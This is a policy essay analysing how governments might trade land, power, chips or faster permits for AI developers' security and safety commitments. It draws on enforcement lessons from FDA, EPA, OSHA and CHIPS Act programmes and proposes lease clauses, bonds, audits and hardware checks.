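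The FDA was also slow to act when a trial did fail. In February 2011 it approved Makena, an injection for preventing premature birth. In the original trial of 463 women, 37% of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. The confirmatory trial had begun in 2009, but once doctors could prescribe Makena, few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo. The researchers recruited most of their 1,708 participants abroad and had no results until 2019. In this trial, 11.0% of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on the placebo, and their babies were no healthier.

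The FDA's outside advisers voted 9–7 for withdrawal that October. The agency's drug centre formally proposed it a year later, and Covis, which by then owned Makena, asked for a hearing. At the hearing in October 2022, the advisers voted 14–1 for withdrawal. The FDA withdrew the drug in April 2023, 12 years after approving it and four years after the trial failed.

Early access had made the promised trial harder to run. It could also make a security commitment harder to keep, because an operator can rebuild an empty server room far more cheaply than one that is serving millions of customers.

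### What changed after Congress gave the FDA more power

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power to enforce the confirmatory trials that companies promise in return for faster approval. The FDA can now require a company to have its trial under way before approval, and companies must report their progress every six months. The law also simplified the process for withdrawing approval and made it illegal to neglect a required trial.

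The FDA first used the simpler procedure on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. The process took about seven months from the proposal to the final withdrawal in February 2024, compared with 30 months for Makena. Pepaxto was an easy case, though, since its maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021.

The FDA's power to insist that confirmatory trials start early may matter more. In March 2024 the agency declined to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug from Regeneron. The company said the only obstacle was that its confirmatory trials hadn't enrolled enough patients. Regeneron couldn't sell the drug until it enrolled more, so it had a much stronger reason to hurry than a company whose drug was already on sale.

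Some statistical evidence supports this approach. MedPath's *Study Highlights Delays in Confirmatory Studies for Accelerated FDA Approvals* reports that companies missed the deadline for 37% of the studies already under way at approval and 61% of those that began later. These percentages match 10 of 27 studies and 11 of 18, so chance could explain the gap. Companies that start early may also be generally better organised. It's too soon to know whether the new law has made trials more punctual, because many of the trials it covers aren't due yet.

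A regulator can also weaken the bargain by granting faster approval too readily. The HHS Office of Inspector General reviewed 24 drugs in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns in 3 of 24 Drugs Reviewed* and had concerns about three approvals. The FDA had granted all three despite objections from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both. Two of the drugs are now off the market, and the confirmatory trial for the third is late.

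The lesson applies fairly well to security commitments. Suppose a lease lets a site open at SL3, which should keep out criminal syndicates, on condition that the developer reaches SL4 within 18 months. The government could refuse to switch on the power until the developer had hired the security staff and ordered the hardware for SL4.

The comparison is less useful for safety commitments. A drug stays the same for decades, so a late trial can still help future patients. According to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Panel to Consider Strategies for Timely Completion of Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trials*, the FDA puts the median time for confirming a cancer drug's benefit at 3.1 years. A developer may replace an AI model within a year. If officials let a developer release a model first and test it over a similar period, few people would still be using it when the results arrived.

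### Very fast reviews for national priorities

In June 2025 the FDA announced a "national priority voucher" that would give chosen drugs a faster review. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* gives a target of one to two months, compared with at least six months under its other priority programmes. A drug could qualify by addressing a public health crisis, offering a breakthrough treatment, meeting a large unmet medical need, bringing manufacturing to the United States or making treatment more affordable.

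When the FDA announced its second batch of vouchers, it said some went to products whose makers had "agreed to increase affordability" or to manufacture in the United States. These vouchers are relevant to AI because a company could earn a faster review by promising something that had little to do with whether its drug worked.

Applicants had to make their case in 350 words or fewer, but the FDA also gave many vouchers to companies that hadn't applied, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. In *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026), the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that wants the pilot to end, examined all 22 vouchers. It notes that the FDA set out its selection criteria in a staff guide only in January 2026, after choosing 18 of the drugs. The group found no stated reason for 13 of the vouchers.

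According to the group's table, the FDA publicly linked only seven of the 22 to affordability or American manufacturing. The actual number may be higher, because Jones Day's *Most Favored Nation Drug Pricing and Manufacturer Agreements* (2025) reports that some manufacturers negotiated for vouchers as part of wider pricing agreements with the government.

The FDA has approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have, according to a Reuters report summarised by McGovern (2026) in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. For the first seven approvals, the Center for Science in the Public Interest calculated an average of 102 days from voucher announcement to approval. One of the seven was a cancer drug that the FDA approved three days after announcing its voucher, so the voucher can't have saved much time. Without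 that drug, the average is 119 days, well over the two-month target, although some companies may not have finished their applications when they received their vouchers.

There are no comparable figures for what the companies did in return. The FDA's programme page gives no date by which a company must cut a price or open a factory, and no penalty for failing to. Some companies may have kept their promises in full, but the public cannot easily check.

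The fast reviews also had drawbacks. The consumer group cites reports that the FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on one voucher drug and still needed more time. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, argued that one to two months was too short for a thorough evaluation, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*. An earlier study found that drugs approved through the FDA's older expedited routes needed 38% more safety-related label changes afterwards than other drugs.

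A faster building permit or grid connection wouldn't shorten an AI model's testing in this way. But if a government promised one developer a quick safety test, the few people qualified to run it might have to set aside their work on another developer's model.

The vouchers depended heavily on one official. The FDA has awarded none since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. In November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, and one source said new applications were no longer advancing. The health department says the pilot continues and the FDA is refining it. Public Citizen objects in *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026) that Congress never authorised it. That also means no statute obliges the next commissioner to continue it. Developers would place less value on an offer that a change in policy could end, whether it was for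 a voucher or for access to chips.

### Project XL

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has bargained with factories that promised to do more than the law required. Under Project XL, which began in 1995, it would consider waiving almost any of its rules if a company could show that the waiver would improve environmental results. The company, regulators and local groups negotiated an agreement, and the EPA then wrote a special rule for the site.

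In 1996, Intel accepted a cap on total emissions from its chip factory site in Chandler, Arizona, in return for being allowed to change its manufacturing processes without waiting for a new air permit review each time. The EPA estimated that this spared Intel 30 to 50 reviews a year. Inspectors could check emissions against the cap, and Intel had a continuing reason to stay under it because it benefited every time it changed a process. A permit that only speeds up construction gives a developer no similar reason to keep its commitments after the building opens.

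Agreements like Intel's took a lot of work. Intel's required 100 meetings of four to six hours each, according to Coglianese and Nash in *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*. Blackman and Mazurek, at the research institute Resources for the Future, found that setting up an XL project cost companies more than $450,000 on average, mostly from dealing with the EPA rather than with local groups. Lawyers also doubted that the EPA had the authority to waive some of the rules.

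Only about 50 companies and other organisations took part fully before the EPA stopped accepting applications in 2003. Each agreement had its own terms and measures, so their combined effect on the environment is hard to estimate.

A frontier developer could easily afford $450,000, since a month's delay at a finished 1-gigawatt site costs hundreds of millions. It would be much more reluctant to spend a year negotiating, because that could use up most of the time the deal was supposed to save. The government could avoid such long negotiations by publishing standard security terms before companies apply.

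### Performance Track

In 2000 the EPA started a larger and simpler programme, the National Environmental Performance Track. To join, a facility needed a good record of obeying environmental law, a system for managing its environmental effects and a plan for keeping local people informed. It also had to set goals beyond what the law required, such as using less water, and report on them every year for three years. In return the EPA praised it publicly, relaxed some paperwork requirements and made it a low priority for routine inspections.

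The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) examined a random sample of 40 members. Of the 30 that had completed a three-year cycle, only two had met all their goals, and the others had most commonly met half of theirs. Performance across the 40 improved by an average of 16% from each facility's starting point, but five facilities got worse.

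The figure of two out of 30 is low partly because the EPA had encouraged members to choose "stretch" goals that they might miss, and its rules said that missing them was no reason to expel a member. The companies therefore had little to lose by promising a lot. If the EPA had imposed a penalty, they would probably have chosen easier goals and met more of them without doing any more for the environment. For the same reason, a government that wanted strong security commitments would have to set the standard itself.

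The EPA also did little to check on members. It visited about 10% of them a year and didn't validate the results they reported. Most members had good records, but 13 of the 35 with recent inspections had more compliance problems than their industry's average on at least one measure. Five of the 40 hadn't been inspected in the past five years, so the EPA was praising them without knowing whether they obeyed the law.

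It did expel members for simple failures. By January 2007 it had asked 20 facilities to leave because they hadn't sent in their reports, and 25 because their management systems fell short. But as of August 2006 it had not removed any facility for breaking environmental law. A disputed violation takes more time and expertise to prove than a missing report.

Coglianese and Nash compared five pairs of similar facilities, each made up of a member and a non-member, and surveyed many more facilities. They found no evidence that members systematically performed better than comparable non-members. Members differed mainly in that they valued government recognition and sought contact with regulators and local groups. A programme that offered AI developers publicity could likewise attract companies that like to be seen as responsible, whether or not their security is better than their rivals'.

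Lisa Jackson, who ran the EPA under President Obama, ended the programme in 2009, saying that it came from "a different era". Before taking office, she had told a newspaper that it was window dressing. Rudavsky (2010) was kinder in *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track*, a report for RAND that found mixed success and encouraged the EPA to keep looking for new approaches.

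### Why bigger rewards attracted fewer companies

Performance Track had 547 members in 2008. The EPA's earlier 33/50 programme had attracted nearly 1,300 companies, which only had to send a letter promising to release less of certain toxic chemicals. Project XL offered far more than either but attracted about 50 participants. Coglianese and Nash found the same pattern across the EPA's voluntary partnerships and call it a "participation paradox". When an agency offers a larger reward, it worries more about giving it to the wrong company and makes the application harder. The added work deters companies more than the larger reward attracts them.

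This suggests that strict conditions may attract few developers, but the EPA's rewards were small. Less frequent inspections, one of Performance Track's main attractions, were available in only 11 of the 57 states and territories, because states carry out most inspections. The programme therefore provides little evidence about how companies respond to a reward worth $333 million a month. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so a trade could succeed with fewer participants than Project XL had.

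### Employers excused from routine inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. An employer applies, and OSHA inspectors visit to check its safety system. The highest rank also requires injury rates below the industry average. OSHA stops routine inspections of accepted members, but still investigates deaths, serious accidents and formal complaints. Members evaluate themselves every year, and OSHA returns every few years to decide whether they still qualify.

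In 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that OSHA lacked the controls to make sure that only qualified sites took part. The number of member sites had grown from 1,039 to 2,174 in five years. OSHA didn't require its regional offices to record what they did after a worker died at a member site. Some sites had stayed in the programmes even though serious safety failings there had contributed to deaths.

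GAO also found that OSHA had set no goals or measures for judging whether the programmes worked. OSHA had commissioned an outside study, but GAO considered it unreliable because of its design and low response rate. In 2013 the Labor Department's inspector general found that 13% of participants had injury rates above their industry's average or citations for breaking safety rules.

OSHA has often pointed out that injury rates at member sites are about half their industry average. This is weak evidence that membership prevents injuries, because OSHA mostly admits sites that are already safer than average. Suppose an industry has four injuries a year for every 100 workers, and OSHA admits only sites with two. If nothing changes after they join, members will still have half the industry's injury rate, even though the programme has prevented no injuries.

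To measure the programme's effect, researchers would need to compare members with equally safe employers that didn't join, and follow both groups over time. Nobody seems to have done this convincingly. Coglianese and Nash studied the programmes after Performance Track and concluded that they do better at attracting outgoing companies than at selecting the best performers.

There is better evidence about the inspections that members avoid. Levine, Toffel and Johnson reported in 2012 on a California programme that inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with similar eligible workplaces that weren't chosen. Because the choice was random, the employers' earlier quality can't explain the difference. The benefit may be smaller at workplaces that are already very safe, but OSHA has taken a risk by giving up inspections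 in return for promises.

A government offering developers land or electricity doesn't need to take that risk. It could reward a developer for accepting a security commitment and still inspect it as often as any other. The same applies to safety commitments, since a developer's good record with last year's model is a poor reason to skip testing this year's.

### Which features went with kept promises

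| Programme | Dated, measurable duty | Independent check | Penalty | What is known about the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | A trial with an agreed completion date | The FDA examines the data | Losing the right to sell the drug | 13% of all approvals had an overdue trial in 2022; about half of recent trials ran late |
| Priority vouchers | None on the programme page | None on the programme page | None on the programme page | Faster approvals; no public record of whether companies kept promises |
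| Project XL | Varied; Intel accepted an emissions cap | Regulators and local groups | Varied; an agency could enforce terms in a permit or rule | About 50 participants; overall effect unclear |
| Performance Track | Three-year goals that members chose | Visits to about 10% of members a year | None for missing a goal | 2 of 30 members met every goal |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | Yearly self-evaluation, but no common target for improvement | OSHA visits every few years | Removal, which OSHA didn't always use after deaths | No reliable estimate of the effect on injuries |

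Accelerated approval has the strongest record of these programmes, and it combines a binding deadline, a result that outsiders can judge and a serious penalty. Performance Track members also had deadlines and numerical goals, but the EPA didn't validate their reports or penalise failure, and few members kept all their promises. This suggests that deadlines and numerical goals aren't enough unless someone checks the results and penalises failure.

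The size of the penalty seems to matter less than whether an agency is willing to use it. The FDA could take away a company's entire revenue from a drug, yet it took four years to act on Makena's failed trial. The EPA's penalty was mild, but the agency quickly removed facilities from its programme if they hadn't filed a report. A security commitment with an inspection on a set date and a modest, automatic charge for missing it might therefore work better than a threat to close the site.

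The case for independent checks is the strongest, because California's inspections came close to a controlled experiment. But it tested whether inspections reduce injuries, and the results may not apply to companies guarding model weights.

The rest of the inference is fairly weak. It relies on five programmes in very different industries, and companies chose whether to join. The programmes' features also tend to occur together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Drug companies had their own reasons to finish their trials, since a successful trial secures a drug's place on the market. An AI developer that has already received its electricity may have no such reason to finish its security work. Safety commitments resemble these examples even less, because a model's dangers are much harder to measure than injuries or emissions.

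## Whether promises can be enforced once access has been given

A developer has the most reason to accept conditions while it is still waiting for land or power. Once its site is open, nobody can take back the time it saved. The government could threaten to close the site, but closing it would also put local people out of work, leave a new power plant without its main customer and perhaps interrupt AI services that federal agencies use. These harms make the threat less credible, so the developer has less to fear from breaking a promise.

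### Who gains power once the building stands

*Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), by the economist Raymond Vernon, describes a similar shift in the opposite direction. A country that wants a copper mine offers a foreign company generous terms, because the company could dig somewhere else. Once the company has sunk its shafts and built a railway, it can't move them, so the government can raise taxes or seize the mine. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain". Chile nationalised its big American-owned copper mines in 1971.

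American offshore wind companies have had a similar experience. In August 2026 a federal court let the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management reconsider construction permits it had already issued (Zhang 2026, *Trump admin to reconsider permits for Atlantic Shores wind project*). Two months later the administration was trying again to withdraw the permit of a $5 billion wind project that was already operating (Farber 2026, *Blowing in the Wind*). These threats were believable because the administration wanted fewer wind farms.

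The same administration wants more data centres, so it would be more reluctant to close one. It also couldn't easily run a frontier training site without the developer's researchers, whereas Chile could keep its mines producing. About two-thirds of the money in a data centre goes into computing equipment, which the developer can move if it finds another building with power.

A developer would still have reason to worry about Vernon's obsolescing bargain. At a 1-gigawatt site, it would have about $13 billion of buildings and power equipment that it couldn't move, and a hostile president might demand new concessions. But for promises made at the start, the developer's bargaining position mostly improves over time, because the government has already delivered its side.

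### Access given once and access given in instalments

A government keeps more influence if the developer has to come back for more. Ranked by how much influence remains after the first grant, the levers look roughly like this:

| Lever | How the government gives access | What it can withhold after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for sites abroad | Export licences, often in batches | The next batch, which may be most of the site |
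| Government compute | Computing time for a project or a year | The rest of the allocation, though a frontier developer would hardly miss it |
| Federal land | One lease, perhaps for 50 years, with regular rent | A rent discount or room to expand |
| Power | A continuous supply, usually from a utility | Very little, unless the supply contract mentions the promise |
| Permits | Once | Almost nothing |

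Electricity supply ranks low as a means of enforcement because the law on undue preference would probably stop most utilities from disconnecting a customer over model weights. A federally owned utility such as the Tennessee Valley Authority might have more freedom to write contracts that allow it.

The ranking is discouraging for domestic sites, since the government's best renewable lever works only abroad.

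### Remedies that leave the site open

Ending a lease is the harshest remedy and probably the least credible. A 1-gigawatt site might earn $0.8–1.7 billion a month at long-contract prices, and its lenders would fight to keep it open. Ending a lease can also be expensive for the government, even when it dislikes the project. The Trump administration agreed to pay Invenergy $765 million to give up four offshore wind leases, according to Law360's *US Pays Energy Co. $765M To Give Up Offshore Wind Leases*. That was a voluntary buyout, and ending a lease for a proven breach should cost much less, but it would still leave officials with an idle data centre.

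Officials would find it easier to delay part of a site than to close all of it. Suppose a 5-gigawatt campus opens in ten blocks, and each new block can start only after inspectors confirm that the earlier ones meet the agreed security standard. At a 10% cost of capital, a finished 500-megawatt block costs about $167 million for every month it stands idle. The government loses much less by delaying one block than by closing the campus, so the developer should take the threat seriously until the tenth block opens. The developer will also want a deadline for the inspectors, since an official could otherwise hold up a finished block to extract new concessions.

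A bond can secure a developer's commitments in the years after the last block opens. Mining companies already have to guarantee the cost of restoring federal land before they dig it up. A developer could get a bank to issue a letter of credit for $500 million, which would cost $5 million a year if the bank charged 1%. After a breach, the government would send the bank the documents specified in the letter and collect the money. The developer would then have to sue to get it back, whereas without a bond the government would have to sue.

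The contract should also set a charge for each failure in advance. Putting off $2 billion of security work for a year saves a developer about $200 million at a 10% cost of capital. A charge of $1 million a day would come to $365 million over that year, which makes delay unprofitable unless the work would also have badly slowed the developer's researchers. However, American courts won't enforce a fixed charge that is out of proportion to the likely harm. The government would have to explain why a day without proper staff vetting does $1 million of harm to the public, and would find it even harder to price a missed safety test.

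A landlord could instead set a high rent and give a discount to developers that certify their compliance. The False Claims Act would then apply, because it covers companies that knowingly use false records to reduce what they owe the government. A developer that lied to keep a $100 million discount could owe three times that amount, plus penalties. Employees often know about a false certificate long before an inspector does, and a whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, or as much as $90 million in this example.

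The Act has already been used against companies that exaggerated their cybersecurity. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, gave itself 104 out of 110 on NIST SP 800-171, one of the standards on IFP's list. An outside consultant put the score at −142. The company took almost a year to correct the score it had reported, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case. The Act would be less useful against a developer that openly admitted missing a standard, or one that certified only that it had tested its models "responsibly".

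A clawback would require the contract to set a price for each month the developer saved. The two sides should also agree at signing how many months the deal is expected to save, because the developer could later claim that its site would have opened early anyway.

The government could also threaten to refuse the developer's next site if it breaks a promise. Suppose breaking the promise saves the developer $1 billion, and a second federal deal would be worth $2 billion to it. If there is a 50% chance that it will want the deal, and a 50% chance that officials would then refuse because of the breach, its expected loss is only $500 million. The threat is stronger against a company with many applications pending. Breakthrough Journal points out that such companies may not want to sue the government, in case officials retaliate against their other projects. But that fear would help officials make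 unreasonable demands as much as it would help them enforce a fair contract.

### What BAAJA does to the threat of revocation

BAAJA weakens the government's power over projects that already have permits, largely because of the administration's attempts to block offshore wind. The Institute for Progress says the two lead Democratic negotiators had paused talks on permitting reform over those attempts. The resulting protection for permit holders also covers data centres. Planetizen's *Final vote on BAAJA may happen this week* (2026) notes that making permits very hard to revoke gives more power to whoever issues them.

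According to Jaramillo, the bill as introduced also protected an agency's decision that a project needed no permit. If that provision survived, an agency that had let a data centre proceed without a permit would struggle to require one later and attach conditions to it.

Bookbinder (2026), in *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, reports that the amended text bars "any new action" that would revoke, suspend or materially change a permit in effect on or after 6 November 2026. There are exceptions, but Bookbinder, who opposed the bill, warns that an agency could owe billions if it failed to prove that one applied. At the original rate of 25% to 50% of the developer's costs, an agency that was 80% sure of its case against a $40 billion site would face an expected loss of $2–4 billion, a risk few officials would take over a missed inspection.

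It matters whether breaking a condition counts as one of the exceptions. A separate House draft, the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Create Expedited Reviews to Transform American Infrastructure Now (CERTAIN) Act*, would expressly let an agency revoke an authorisation if the holder had "materially breached" its terms. Jaramillo's list of exceptions in the original BAAJA includes fraud and violations of law but does not mention breach. Breaking a condition in a water permit is normally a violation of law, but breaking a promise about model testing in a separate agreement may be only a breach of contract.

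Agencies can reduce this problem by using remedies that don't revoke or change the permit. For example, a bank can pay out on a letter of credit, or a landlord can withdraw a rent discount under terms the developer accepted at the start.

### An operator, a tenant and a skipped evaluation

Suppose an operator leases a federal site on the terms of President Biden's 2025 order and rents the whole building to a developer. The developer does the first and longest stage of a model's training there. It then copies the model to its own private data centre, finishes the training and starts selling access. The operator had promised the government an evaluation before release, but the developer never hands the model over.

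Only the operator could be in breach, because the order let a tenant work at the site without signing the agreement on evaluations. Under the wording in the Federal Register, the operator could say it had promised only to "facilitate" evaluations and was always willing to help. If its lease went further and guaranteed the evaluation, the operator would be in breach if the evaluation didn't happen, even though only its tenant could have done it.

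The developer might also argue that the order didn't cover the finished model. The evaluation term applied to models that a company developed, changed, ran or kept on the federal land, or "in the course of work performed on the site". The half-trained model was on the site, but the finished one has different weights and was never there. A court might reject this argument, but the government would be relying on that ruling to punish a landlord for its tenant's behaviour elsewhere.

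A better lease could include wording like this:

> 1. No company may train, modify or store an AI model at the site until it has signed this agreement with the Government.
> 2. A "covered model" is any model that received at least 5% of its training computation at the site, and any model derived from it, wherever the developer trains, stores or offers it.
> 3. The developer shall give the evaluator the final version of each covered model at least 30 days before customers or the developer's own staff use it for anything except testing.
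> 4. A developer that misses this deadline shall pay the charge in Schedule A. The operator shall suspend the developer's use of the site until the developer delivers the model, and is not in breach for doing so.

The developer would now owe the duty directly to the government, and moving the model to another building wouldn't end it. The operator would have a reason to act against its tenant to protect its own lease. For a real safety commitment, the lease would also have to specify which test results would block a release. For a security commitment, it should require the developer to give the weights the same protection wherever it copies them.

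A determined developer could still do only 4.9% of the training at the site, or train a new model on the old one's answers and deny that the new model was "derived". The government would need to know how much computing the developer did elsewhere, and the operator can't provide that information.

### What outside auditors can establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. The auditors might examine a model's internal workings, interview staff and see how the company divides its computing power. Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence an audit justifies. The third column below applies the levels to the developer in the example.

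| Level | Basis of the audit | What auditors could probably establish | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information the company provides, often about one system | How the version they received performed in tests | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | Whether internal records show that the company released the version they tested | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
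| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a check of all the relevant systems and processes | Whether those records are reliable | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | That the developer hasn't hidden an important model or test result | Not yet feasible |

A lease signed soon could realistically require AAL-2, which should be enough to catch a developer that skipped an evaluation, whether by oversight or in the hope that nobody would ask, but might not catch one that kept two sets of records. Good auditors may also be hard to find, because the supply of auditors is small and a White House body has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

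Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion, even if correct, may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its model or the software around it. They recommend occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, a new review after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of the rest. A lease could follow the same pattern, with a yearly inspection of the building, an evaluation of every new model and a continuous record of how much data leaves the server rooms.

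An auditor that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient, and Brundage and colleagues want the industry to look urgently for other ways to pay auditors. A government landlord could easily do this by adding the cost to the rent and choosing the auditor itself.

Some promises are much easier to check than others, even for a good auditor. Suppose a lease limits the number of people who can copy the model weights to 20. The auditor can list the accounts with access, try an account that shouldn't have it, and record what happens. A second auditor would get the same result. These checks will show whether the developer kept its promise, though not whether one of the 20 is a spy.

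Suppose the lease requires the developer to hold back any model that poses an "unreasonable risk" of helping someone make a pathogen. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same test results show such a risk, and in court the developer would call the less strict auditor as its witness.

Construction contracts often deal with this kind of dispute by naming an engineer who decides whether the work is good enough to pay for. A lease could likewise name a panel of experts and make its decision binding unless the panel acted dishonestly or ignored the agreed procedure. A judge could then review the panel's conduct without having to decide whether the model was dangerous. The developer would be letting outsiders block one of its products, so it would probably want a lot more in return than for limiting access to the weights.

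### What the chips themselves could report

Auditors could eventually use hardware to check some of the claims they now have to take on trust. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes several ways to do this. Chips could securely record how much computation a training run used, which would help determine whether a model had passed the 5% threshold. They could also record which other chips they were connected to, which would help show whether a developer had assembled a cluster large enough for frontier training. The government could use these records without seeing the model or its training data.

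A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be much more than 1,000 kilometres away. This could distinguish a chip in Virginia from one in Beijing, but not a chip at a federal site from one at a private site nearby.

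The most powerful idea is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence. If the licence expired every six months, a developer would have to keep asking the government to renew it, even at a domestic site where the government had otherwise given up its leverage. But anyone who stole the licensing keys might be able to shut down a large part of the country's AI computing, and a developer could reasonably fear that a president would use the licences to press unrelated demands.

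Of these tools, location checks are the closest to use, and in December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software for them. The others mostly need more research. O'Gara and colleagues, whose report came out of an August 2024 workshop, stress that a chip's owner can physically tamper with it, and that a state could do so with great skill. They also expect changes to chip designs to take a long time to reach data centres. A lease signed in 2027 should therefore not depend on offline licensing, though it could require the developer to adopt location checks and computation records once an agreed body approves them.

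A chip might prove that the developer ran a safety evaluation for 10,000 hours, but none of this hardware can show whether the evaluation tested the right things.

### What happened to Intel's conditions

The CHIPS Act is the closest thing to a full test of enforcement, because companies in a strategic industry received large public benefits under binding contracts. The Commerce Department could take back an entire award if the recipient significantly expanded certain chip production in China or another country of concern within ten years. It could also do this if the recipient engaged in some kinds of joint research or technology licensing. The department generally paid companies as they reached agreed milestones. Companies that received more than $150 million had to share some of their profits if a project did much better than forecast.

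In November 2024 Intel signed an agreement to receive up to $7.86 billion towards factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon, and it soon received $2.2 billion. But it lost almost $19 billion that year. In February 2025 it delayed the opening of its first Ohio factory, once planned for 2025, until 2030 or 2031.

In August 2025 the Trump administration turned the rest of Intel's award into an investment. Intel would get the $5.7 billion still unpaid, plus $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. In return, the government would get 9.9% of the company at $20.47 a share. Intel announced that the government would drop the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the first $2.2 billion, to give the company "permanency of capital". The amended contract also removed the project milestones and let Intel collect the $5.7 billion early, but kept restrictions on share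 buybacks, changes of control and expansion in certain countries.

Paying in stages gave the government leverage, because it still held most of the money when Intel ran into trouble. Officials used that leverage to get shares instead of insisting on the original schedule. The restriction on foreign expansion, the condition most like a security commitment, stayed in place. The government also received the right to buy another 5% of Intel cheaply if the company gave up majority ownership of its factory business, a remedy that doesn't require closing a factory.

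A few days later, the Commerce Department moved to take back $7.4 billion from Natcast, a non-profit running a chip research centre, arguing that the Biden administration had set it up unlawfully. The department was evidently willing to reclaim money from an organisation it didn't want, but it gave up its claim on Intel because it considered the company too important to lose. The government would probably treat a frontier developer with a $40 billion site more like Intel.

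The comparison is imperfect because Intel was in much worse financial shape than a successful AI developer, and the change of administration also mattered. Still, Intel's contract had the stages and clawbacks that supporters of the trade recommend, and the government agreed to remove many of them within a year. Some remedies depend less on officials' willingness to use them. A whistleblower can start a False Claims Act case without waiting for an agency, although the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss it. Congress could also require agencies to publish any plan to waive an AI commitment at least 60 days before signing the waiver.

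## Whether the trade would favour insiders or serve politics

Officials who can waive a developer's promises usually also decide who gets access. Large companies could use their influence to get favourable terms. An agency could be lenient with sites it wants to succeed. Politicians could withhold land or electricity to get concessions unrelated to safety or security.

### How large companies could shape the terms

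*Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), drawing on earlier research, defines regulatory capture as a regulator advancing the interests of the industry it oversees instead of the public's. Capture doesn't require bribery. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and benefit 300 million people by $20 each. The public would gain $1 billion more than the companies lost, but the companies would hire lawyers to fight the rule and hardly anyone else would write a letter supporting it. Frontier AI closely fits the conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues make capture more likely: technology that changes fast, companies that know more than their regulators, and a few firms that hold most of the resources.

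Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of regulatory capture. The experts mainly feared that companies' influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that stressed some goals too heavily. Fifteen of them mentioned companies' ability to set the agenda. These are opinions, but they suggest that if developers captured the trade, they would get valuable access for very little in return.

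Strict terms can also help established companies that already meet them. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). If a lease required that clearance before a site could open, a newcomer with equally good security might open 18 months later than a company that already had it.

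Some costs also weigh more heavily on small sites. Suppose a security programme costs $200 million whatever the size of the site. At $40 billion a gigawatt and a 10% cost of capital, the deal would have to save a 100-megawatt site six months to cover that, a 1-gigawatt site 18 days, and a 5-gigawatt site less than four days. Safety commitments similarly weigh more heavily on companies with few customers, because testing a model costs about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a billion.

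Few start-ups could afford a frontier data centre even without these costs, so the companies most at risk are probably the handful just behind the leaders. Being left out of the deal could hurt them more than the cost of complying. If two developers get power a year early and a third doesn't, the third falls a year behind, even if the conditions would have cost little to meet.

### The competition clauses in President Biden's order

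Executive Order 14141 tried to deal with this by requiring the Secretaries of Defense and Energy to consult the Attorney General about how their choice of winners would affect competition in AI. It also encouraged the chair of the Federal Trade Commission to take part. But the secretaries could ignore the advice, and nobody had to publish it. The timetable also left only about two months between the close of bidding and the choice of winners, while a serious investigation of a large merger often takes around a year.

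The place reserved for a consortium of smaller organisations would have been hard to fill at a cost of $40 billion a gigawatt, though the order promised technical help with applications. Because owners could rent out their sites, a consortium could also have won a lease and let the whole building to one of the largest developers, in which case the secretaries would have met their obligation without adding a competitor to the market.

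The clause on spare capacity was weaker still. It required owners and operators to "develop plans" to offer start-ups any computing power they weren't using for frontier training or other purposes. The Federal Register text set no minimum, so a company that used all its capacity to train its own models would not have had to offer start-ups any.

A fixed share would have been worth more. At 2 kilowatts a chip, 5% of a 1-gigawatt site is 25,000 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI has. Start-ups would rent them, so the developer would lose only the difference between that rent and what the chips would otherwise have earned. However, outsiders' software would be running in a building designed to keep spies out, so the operator would have to separate the machines running it completely from the ones holding model weights.

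The secretaries also had to consider whether an applicant had already won a site. This was probably the most useful clause, because it dealt directly with concentration and anyone could check the answer. But it was one of sixteen criteria with no fixed weights, and the last allowed "other considerations" of national security or the public interest, so a secretary could have defended almost any choice. A firm limit of one site per developer would have done more to spread access, although some land might have stayed empty if only two or three developers qualified.

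### When the agency needs the sites to succeed

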